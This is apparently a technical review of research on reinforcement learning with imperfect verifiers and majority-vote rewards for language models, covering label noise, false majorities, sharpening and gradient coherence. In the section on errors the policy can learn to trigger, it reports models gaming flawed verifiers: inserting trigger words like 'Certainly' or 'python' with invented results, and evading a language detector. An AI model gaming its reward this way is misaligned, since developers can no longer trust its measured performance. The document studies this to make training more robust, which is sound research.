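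Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a mistake in one pass could cancel out in the next. An error in an answer key, however, recurs every time the problem is used. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case with 12,769 maths problems whose labels were wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first cleaned the data, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier dataset were right. Training the same model on the remaining wrong labels left it 8.5–10 points less accurate than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding it only for putting its answer in a box. When they mixed wrong labels with correct ones, the drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

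Training on random whole numbers as labels made the model 6.7–27.8 points worse than it had been before training. J would rank these labels as less harmful than the model's own mistakes, but they did more harm. A random number almost never matches any rollout, so J is close to zero. The model's own mistakes match some of its wrong rollouts and none of its correct ones, so J is more clearly negative. In both cases the errors depend on the particular answer, so the equation's assumption that all wrong outputs are equally likely to get a reward doesn't hold.

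The distinction also matters for methods that correct for errors, because a global error rate doesn't show which answer is wrong on which problem. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the two error rates on labelled examples and use them to correct the rewards, which improved maths accuracy by up to 6.7 points with existing reward models. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on labels from the model's own errors and found no significant improvement.

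Some lasting errors do no visible damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 Python tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and always accepts certain wrong programs, while the replacement has about 105 tests per task. Over 400 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but accuracy on other tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the stronger tests. The statistical analysis put the likely loss below 0.75 points.

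Zhang then examined all 2,821 false positives and judged about 48% of them to be truly faulty programs. Most of the rest came from problems in the stronger tests or in how they were used. Their share of the rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The policy therefore seems never to have learned a general way to fool the tests, though this is reassuring only for small models and fairly short runs.

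### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The most dangerous false positives are triggered by a feature that the policy can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues studied these by building verifiers with known flaws. They used addition and subtraction of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a close variant of GRPO for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

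They compared random errors with four systematic ones. Two verifiers rejected correct answers depending on whether the output contained a common mathematical formatting mark. Others accepted wrong answers within a set percentage of the true value, or accepted any output that contained a particular word. Afterwards they measured pass@1 on 500 new problems with a correct verifier:

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
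|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
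| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% when sampled as in training, or 53.3% and 28.3% with less random sampling.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning, but the harm was not always small. OLMo lost 13.5 points with 50% random false negatives, more than it lost with 50% random false positives. This order fits Rad and colleagues' theory for late training, but Qwen showed the opposite. The models also learned to avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answer got a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both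 then improved at the arithmetic.

When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then had the same reward, so the advantages disappeared and learning plateaued. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy began its solutions with the word and continued with mostly sound arithmetic, but its reward now depended little on whether the arithmetic was right.

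With "python" as the trigger, the policy collapsed into writing Python-like code followed by an invented result. At the start of training, ordinary arithmetic earned a reward in about one attempt in five, while an output containing "python" always earned one.

This verifier never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not fall below zero. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, the policy should have improved or, at worst, stayed the same. Instead it lost nearly all its ability, because the false positives rewarded one behaviour that led to wrong answers.

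To predict which triggers are harmful, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. They compute each rollout's advantage A* from gold rewards and average it over the set S_t of rollouts that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ_{y ∈ S_t} A*(y)

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, each in 5–15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

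| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

A trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause collapse if it is frequent. In the first row, the policy ended up repeating the instructions instead of solving the problem. If the trigger is rare, the policy usually drops it before it becomes common. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions and lead to a plateau, even when they are rare at first.

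The policy's starting habits can matter more than the verifier's initial error rate. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the verifier were perfect. Another verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. It made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse in a shorter run.

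The policies exploited a trigger less when it was unreliable. When "python" produced a false positive only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and at 50% the policies did not exploit it.

Occasionally using a correct verifier also helped, but how often it was needed depended on the flaw. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays. With "python", the same frequency slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing collapse required the correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the flawed verifier rewarded everything, it gave no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier.

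### Results across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi also broadly conclude from their 58 studies that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. This distinction resolves some apparent contradictions. Plesner and colleagues, who studied random reversals, found that imperfect verifiers were good enough, while Zhu and Kang, who studied wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes, found noisy data destructive.

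Some results still don't fit the theory. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated reversals on 40% of questions, scoring 72.0% on MATH-500 compared with 75.9% after clean training.

That difference is a reason for caution about the whole field, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. The reviewers found no training studies of verifier errors in long agent tasks.

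They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a verifier that is accurate on a fixed test set may be less accurate on the outputs the policy later learns to produce.

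## When the most common answer is wrong

A *false majority* occurs when the most common answer is wrong. Youden's J is negative on every problem with a false majority, so training on votes tends to make the policy worse at that problem. The damage compounds because each update changes the policy that produces the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a closed loop.

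When a wrong answer wins the vote, at least as many rollouts give that answer as give the correct one, so false positives (wrong solutions that are rewarded) are at least as common as false negatives (correct solutions that are not). *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with rewards based on votes. False positives made up most of the reward errors throughout training and 82% of them at the end, while overall reward accuracy fell only from 94.67% to 94.21%.

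Sampling more rollouts doesn't break the loop if the policy's most likely answer is wrong. For questions with only two possible answers, Wang and colleagues prove that the chance of a vote going against the policy's more likely answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

where m is the number of rollouts and ρ is the probability that a rollout is correct. If ρ is 0.4, the vote is wrong about 65% of the time with 3 rollouts, 79% with 15 and 95% with 65.

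### One problem, round by round

He and colleagues work out what happens to a single problem if each round of training continues until the policy is the best possible one for that round's reward. "Best" here means the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the policy that began the round. This problem has a known solution:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

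The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer is therefore multiplied by e^(1/β), the others stay as they were, and then all of them are rescaled to add up to 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds grow by the same factor in every round:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a bigger jump. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.72 per round. Suppose a policy answers 18 with probability 0.40 and the correct answer, 24, with probability 0.35, while the remaining 0.25 is scattered over other wrong answers:

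| Completed rounds | 18 (wrong majority) | 24 (correct) | Other wrong answers | 24, if an answer key set the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The formula amplifies whichever answer gets the reward. A wrong answer's lead of five percentage points is enough to turn a policy that was right about a third of the time into one that is almost always wrong.

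The table assumes that 18 wins every vote. With only eight rollouts, however, the correct answer, 24, would by chance win the first vote outright about 36% of the time, if the other wrong answers are all different. By the last row, it would win fewer than one vote in 10,000.

The calculation also depends on resetting the reference policy at the start of each round. If a developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout, the penalty stops the rise at 0.64 in this example. This protects the correct answer only if the penalty is strong, since with β = 0.1 the rise doesn't stop until above 0.999.

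### The sharpening theorem and its assumptions

In March 2026, He and colleagues generalized this calculation into a theorem about training on votes. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability p rises at every step. They conclude that p converges to 1, with 1 − p shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. In the limit, the policy gives only the answer that won the first vote. The solutions that lead to this answer keep their original proportions, so training has only *sharpened* the policy, concentrating probability on outputs it already preferred without adding a new way to solve the problem.

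Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, credits Audrey Huang and colleagues with an earlier theory of self-improvement as sharpening towards responses to which a model already assigns high probability. The theorem by He and colleagues applies this idea to repeated voting, where the reward changes with the policy.

The second assumption is too weak for the conclusion. A probability can rise at every step without approaching 1. For example, it could go from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, covering half the distance to 0.50 each time. The proof in the paper's appendix actually uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to that round's best policy. Then p does converge to 1, but the remaining distance eventually shrinks by a factor of about

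1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

per step. This equals the stated e^(−1/β) only if η is 1, meaning that every update goes all the way. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the remaining distance halves about every 110 updates, whereas fully optimized rounds would more than halve it each time. The theorem is therefore more reliable about where training ends than about how fast it gets there.

He et al. tested the first assumption on four problems from MATH-500, training on each separately for 50 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step. In all four cases, the most common answer stayed the same and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98%. But using 1,024 rollouts removes nearly all the randomness from the vote, and their ordinary training runs used eight per step.

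Ding calculates the average effect of much smaller votes. Take a question with two possible answers and three rollouts per vote, and let p be the probability of one of the answers. Under the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected change in that answer's log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it, so the leading answer gains on average. GRPO gives the same formula multiplied by √2. But F is only an average, and it is close to zero when the two answers are nearly tied, so a few chance votes at the start can then determine which answer takes over.

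The majority answer to a problem can change from right to wrong during ordinary training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem's votes while training three models on four mathematical benchmarks. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse or never became reliable, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third of training. About 41% of the samples were correct while the winning answers were still changing often, but only about 3% were correct after the votes settled. Problems that had got worse rarely recovered.

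Under the theorem, a correct answer that starts as the majority should go on to win. Random variation in the votes could explain some of the reversals. Others may have occurred because Lin and colleagues trained on many problems at once, so updates from one problem could change the answers to another. The theorem does not account for this effect.

Across their runs, they classify 44.5% of problems as right both before and after training, 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. They conclude that the usual gains in accuracy are largely an illusion of learning. That conclusion seems too harsh, because a policy that goes from solving a problem half the time to solving it every time has become more useful, even if it hasn't learned anything new.

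For Llama on MATH-500, 53.8% of problems were degraded. If the model had ended up always failing these problems, its final accuracy could not have been above 46.2%, but Lin and colleagues report a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. Unless the 52.1% comes from an earlier point in training, the model must still have solved many of the degraded problems some of the time.

### Training on 25 single problems

To see whether training corrects errors or only amplifies existing preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems chosen at random from MATH-500. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was a confidence score, the average log-probability of the generated tokens. The experiment therefore tests sharpening in general and provides only indirect evidence about voting.

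A model's *greedy* answer is the one it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, even when that answer was wrong.

The outcome depended mainly on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. On the two problems where the model improved, its greedy answer was wrong at first, but the solution with the highest confidence among the eight samples was usually right, and training moved the model towards it. On the problem where the model got worse, the highest reward alternated between correct and incorrect solutions. Sharpening can therefore correct a greedy answer if a better answer already gets a higher reward. The same could happen when the reward comes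 from votes, because a policy's greedy answer is not always its most common sampled answer.

With so few problems, the observed 12% rate is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The result also comes from a single small model, and a stronger one might start with more correct preferences to amplify.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained on votes across the whole AMC set. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gradually learned to solve most of the problems on which its initial vote had been right, and occasionally solved others. On some problems it failed to recover a solution that had been available at the start. Wang and colleagues attribute this to repeated reinforcement of a wrong majority answer.

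### How common false majorities are

If sharpening were the whole story, a policy's final pass@1 would equal the share of problems on which its initial vote was right. Liao and colleagues report the numbers needed for a rough comparison, all for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Benchmark | pass@1 before training | Vote of 16 correct, before training | Vote of 16 wrong, before training | pass@1 after TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
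| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 48.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% | 15.8% |

The most common answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, rising from about a third of problems on MATH-500 to about four fifths on AIME. This happens less often with stronger models. In Zuo and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was wrong on 63% of AIME problems.

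On AMC, the score after training is almost exactly the initial voting accuracy. It is about one problem lower on AIME and eight points higher on MATH-500. Training used votes over 64 rollouts instead of 16, which may explain part of the difference on MATH-500, and transfer between problems may explain the rest. The close match on AMC may be partly luck. Zuo and colleagues report an initial voting accuracy on AMC for the same model that is more than 20 points below its final score, so the comparison seems to depend on how researchers sample from the untrained model.

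Hard science questions produce many false majorities too. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports voting results for two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, on 198 biology, chemistry and physics questions. The most common answer was wrong on 63.1% of the questions for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly over single attempts, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

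Despite those averages, voting lowered accuracy on most individual questions (56.6% for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama). If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts but gives one wrong answer more often, a reliable vote reduces its accuracy on that question to zero. Large gains on a minority of questions, up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, made up for the losses. Chemistry had the highest share of losses for both models. Sharpening would make these gains and losses permanent, because a trained policy no longer produces the less common answers from which someone could pick the right one.

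Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with such a loss. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and then sampled 32 answers to each. After training on votes, at least one answer was correct for 77.5% of the problems, compared with 92.5% after training on true answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 50% and 95%. Some of the gap may be due to the true answers improving the models rather than the votes damaging them.

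Training on majority votes can do little for a model whose most common answer is almost never correct. Wang and colleagues trained several models on AIME 2025 using majority votes as the reward and measured their accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.8% and 0.3%, both collapsed before the end. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.1% to 17.4%.

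### Problems that the system writes itself

People wrote the problems in all of these experiments. Some self-evolving systems generate their own problems, which removes the need for a problem set but can raise the risk of false majorities. Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced one such system, R-Zero, in 2025. One model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers them and trains on its own majority votes.

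According to He and colleagues, R-Zero gives the proposer the highest reward for problems on which the solver's confidence is about 50%, meaning about half of its answers agree. A penalty for repetition encourages variety. The 50% target makes sense if agreement is a good measure of accuracy, because in Rad and colleagues' equation a policy learns fastest from problems it solves half the time.

But the proposer's reward measures agreement. When half of the solver's answers agree, its accuracy can be anywhere from zero to one half, or somewhat higher if it writes the same answer in different forms. In the earlier example, exactly half of the eight rollouts agreed on the wrong answer, 18, so that problem would earn the proposer the maximum reward, and the solver would then train on the wrong label.

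A proposer that aims for half agreement avoids near-unanimous votes, which are the most dependable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem and compared each answer's frequency with its correctness. Very frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of middling frequency were unpredictable, and the researchers identify them as a main source of reward errors.

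A proposer also keeps supplying new problems near the solver's current limit, where the solver is uncertain. On a fixed problem set, the policy's answers usually agree more as training continues, and it eventually stops learning from problems on which they all match. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system built on R-Zero's code that alternates five training steps for the proposer with ten for the solver. The system computes the proposer's reward from eight solver answers. The solver's reward dropped sharply with each new set of problems because the problems had become harder.

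Mistakes can also carry over from one cycle to the next. If the solver learns a wrong method from a wrong majority answer, the proposer's next reward depends on how consistently the solver applies that method. A developer would have trouble noticing the mistake, because newly written problems have no answer key. Measuring label accuracy requires a person, a stronger model or a program to solve the problems independently.

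Even so, self-written problems don't always lead to a rapid decline. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains models to reason about images without any outside data. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three iterations and 56.6% after five. Five iterations are too few to rule out a later decline, and a rising test score doesn't show that most of the training labels were right. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B doubled its AIME score with TTRL even though its initial votes were wrong on about four problems in five.

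## Why wrong labels can still improve a model

Every problem updates the same weights, so training on one problem also changes a policy's answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is why voting works as well as it does. The weights change once per batch of problems, so wrong labels do serious damage only if many of them push the weights in the same direction. Otherwise their errors largely cancel, while the useful parts of the update add up.

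### One update from many problems

For each problem in a batch, GRPO computes a gradient g_i by adding up the gradients of its rollouts, with each rollout's advantage as its weight. The batch update is the sum over all B problems:

G = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B

The *gold update* uses rewards from an answer key, and the *majority-vote update* uses rewards from a majority vote over the same rollouts. The two updates differ only because of problems where the majority answer is wrong, since a correct majority answer gives the same rewards as the answer key.

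In a large batch, a wrong label has little influence even on its own problem. Wilson and colleagues tested eight problems by making small changes to the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. The other problems in a large batch together outweigh that advantage. With 64 to 128 problems per batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share was 0.83% with 64 problems. With only eight problems, it was about 3% to 30%, depending on the model.

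In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems. By a first-order estimate, the update trained on these votes still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those problems. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other problems in the batch, which contributed almost exactly as much with voted labels as with true answers.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

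To compare the two updates, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

G_mv = (1 − β) · G_gold + E⊥

The number β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts like a lower learning rate. The remainder, E⊥, changes what the policy learns. Its length relative to the gold update is the *misdirection*:

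R⊥ = ‖E⊥‖ / ‖G_gold‖

Together they determine the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(G_mv, G_gold) = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R⊥²)

At the start of training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a shrinkage of −0.055 and a misdirection of 0.428. The votes therefore moved the policy slightly further along the gold direction than the true answers did, but the overall movement was about 22° off that direction.

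How much misdirection remains in a larger batch depends on error coherence. Suppose a walker takes 100 steps of one metre each. Steps in random directions typically leave the walker about 10 metres from the start, while steps in a single direction cover all 100 metres. Gradients add up in the same way. Wilson and colleagues measure coherence as the average alignment between the gradients of different problems, written ρ_e for the errors and ρ_g for the gold gradients. If a fraction ε of the problems has a false majority, then

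R⊥² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

where s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of an error and a gold gradient, and the errors include only their parts at right angles to the gold update.

If the errors share no direction, ρ_e is zero, so the numerator of the last fraction stays at 1 while the denominator grows with the batch. Misdirection then falls towards zero, however many labels are wrong. If the errors do share a direction, the numerator also grows with the batch, so misdirection levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g) and a larger batch cannot bring it below that value.

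For example, suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, and ρ_g is 0.02:

| Problems per batch | Misdirection if ρ_e = 0 | Misdirection if ρ_e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,560 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The formula follows from the rules for adding vectors, so it holds for any reward. Whether votes can replace an answer key depends on how coherent their errors are.

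Random errors are the simplest case. Flipping each gold reward independently with probability ε < 1/2 multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε (Youden's J), so the update gets smaller but keeps its direction.

### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout, which let them recalculate the update under any reward without generating new text. They had to allow for differences between problems, because most of a problem's gradient is specific to that problem. Even two gold updates from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 to 0.84.

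They corrected for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904:

c∞ = X / √(Y · Z)

X is the cosine between the majority-vote update from one half and the gold update from the other. Y is the cosine between the two halves' gold updates, and Z is the cosine between their majority-vote updates. The result estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates would be in a very large batch.

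| Model | Gold with gold (Y) | Votes with gold (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

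An estimated cosine can exceed 1, even though the true value can't. All five estimates are close to 1, although the evidence is weaker for the Llama models. The lower end of the interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct corresponds to an angle of about 23°.

Direct measurements of gradient coherence on Qwen3-4B-Base agree with this. Gradients computed from gold labels had an average cosine similarity with one another of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0066 on problems where it was wrong. For the errors that voting introduced, the corresponding averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what random rewards produce.

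These comparisons leave out problems on which all 16 rollouts earned the same gold reward, since an answer key gives no gradient there. They therefore exclude the hardest problems, where every rollout is wrong and a vote cannot be right but can still produce a gradient. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 problems in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch, the corrected cosine was 0.985, with an interval that still included 1. They conclude that the extra problems make the update larger without changing its direction. That may be true on average over many batches, but in this batch misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The lengths they report imply that the angle between the two updates grew from about 22° to 28°.

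### The same number of errors, with and without a pattern

Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base rollouts in two ways to separate the number of errors from their coherence. The first method flipped rewards at random. The second flipped them by length, taking the reward from the longest correct answers and giving one to the shortest wrong answers, so the errors favoured short answers on every problem.

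| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random did not change the direction of the average update, though the figure at 30% is too noisy for a reliable interval. When labels were flipped by length, flipping 20% turned the update most of the way to a right angle from the gold update, and flipping 30% made it point slightly away from the gold update.

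Rewards that favour one kind of answer everywhere also did worse than voting, which scored 0.997 on these rollouts. Intuitor, the self-certainty method of Zhao and colleagues, scored 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for answer length. On the two Llama models, its corrected scores were 0.79 and 0.76. A separately trained reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, scored 0.98.

But an update can be good even when the label errors are highly coherent. The reward model's errors were more coherent than those from flipping labels by length, yet its update stayed close to the gold update. Much of the errors' shared direction probably lay along the gold update, where it changes only the size of the step.

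### Where votes fall behind

A good direction at each step doesn't guarantee the same result at the end of training. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with votes and one with true answers. They analysed about 20 steps of 256 problems. The votes remained useful throughout, even though the majority answer was correct on only 35% of the training problems at step 20. Misdirection had fallen to 0.24 by that step. The cosine between the vote-based update and the gold update in the same batch dropped to 0.81 at step 10, for reasons the researchers can't explain, but had risen to 0.97 by step 20.

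Some of the improvement extended to problems outside the training set. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the original model's majority vote was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those, while 3 of the other 68 had gone from right to wrong. Chance variation between samples would account for only about 5 of the 13 corrections. The rest can't be explained by training that reinforced the existing majority answer to each problem, because the model never trained on these problems.

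But the copy trained on true answers improved more. On all of MATH-500, it ended with a maj@64 of 0.845, compared with 0.772 for the copy trained on votes and 0.747 for the original model. With one attempt per problem, training on votes achieved about 90% of the gain from training on true answers (23.7 points against 26.2), but it achieved only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64. Training on votes mostly taught the policy to give its most common answer more often, while training on true answers did more to change which answer was most common.

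Wilson and colleagues doubled the voting batch to 512 problems, which didn't clearly help. At step 10, maj@64 on the hardest problems was 0.545, compared with 0.582 with true answers, a difference that could be due to chance. They infer that misdirection within single steps doesn't explain the gap.

Errors can also build up from one step to the next. Over steps 3 to 11, the voting errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold gradients. Their sum grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.594. Randomly reversing the errors' directions, which removed any shared drift, lowered this exponent to 0.540, with a range of 0.522 to 0.576. The voting errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than a random walk but more slowly than the gold gradients, whose exponent was 0.762.

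A difference this small matters little over nine steps but could matter over hundreds. By the same arithmetic as for batches, if the average cosine stayed at 0.030, the shared part of the errors would dominate after about 33 steps, longer than these runs lasted. This is a rough extrapolation, since the errors could become more or less alike later. Ding bases a theory of collapse on a shared direction of this general kind.

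The training result also comes from one model, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The measurements on Llama models cover only the start of training, so they can't show whether the errors would stay incoherent as those models changed.

### Training only on false majorities

He and colleagues tested more extreme cases, in which almost every reward favoured a wrong answer. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six MATH-500 problems, using the same confidence reward as in their 25 single-problem runs. The highest-reward rollout was usually wrong on all six problems. Even so, the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to correct.

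The choice of those two test problems was biased, because they were the only two of those 25 that had gone from wrong to correct when the model trained on them. The model already tended to be more confident in correct solutions to them than in wrong ones, so any general increase in its confidence might have fixed them. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer can help on other problems, but not how often it does.

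Wrong labels cancelling out can't explain this result either, because each update used only one problem. He and colleagues suggest that the sharpening itself carries over to other problems. A policy that learns to prefer its most confident solutions will improve on any problem where those solutions are correct, even if they were wrong on the training problem.

Their other experiment used majority votes as labels. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the votes. During training they took only eight rollouts per problem, so one or two majority votes were right in a few early steps. After step 100, every label was wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, and the model did not collapse.

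He et al. think that a model trained on only 32 problems memorizes their answers without much change to its general behaviour. This would explain why the model avoids collapse, but not why it improves on other problems. Cancellation may contribute, but probably not much. For the same model, Wilson et al. estimate that the shared part of the gold update outweighs the problem-specific part only in batches of more than about 43 problems. He et al. also used the same 32 problems throughout training, so the errors could recur from step to step. The improvement could also come from the policy learning to finish its solutions and present the answer properly, which helps on any problem.

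He and colleagues' model improved on other problems even though it ended up with only wrong votes on its 32 training problems. An experiment by Wang and colleagues need not conflict with this result. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 with almost entirely wrong votes, and its accuracy fell to zero as its answers became nearly unanimous, but they measured that accuracy on the training problems. The models also differed, and Wang and colleagues' had very few correct solutions to strengthen.

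### Labels from a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang provide the strongest evidence against relying on wrong labels. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, and they found no harmless level.

When trained only on wrong labels, the model received an average reward about 2.5 times as high as with correct labels, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. It also became certain of its answers sooner. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The trained model was slightly better than the original on a single attempt, but with several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower. Rewarding the model only for putting an answer in a box worked at least as well as training on wrong labels, so the small gain on single attempts may have had little to do with mathematics.

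Changing the algorithm did not make up for the wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, including one that corrects for errors and was given the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

These results conflict less with those of Wilson and colleagues than they appear to. Zhu and Kang mainly compare wrong labels with correct ones, and Wilson and colleagues also found that true answers gave the better model. Training length matters too. With only wrong labels, accuracy in Zhu and Kang's runs peaked around step 200 of 600 and then declined, which a 20-step experiment would have missed.

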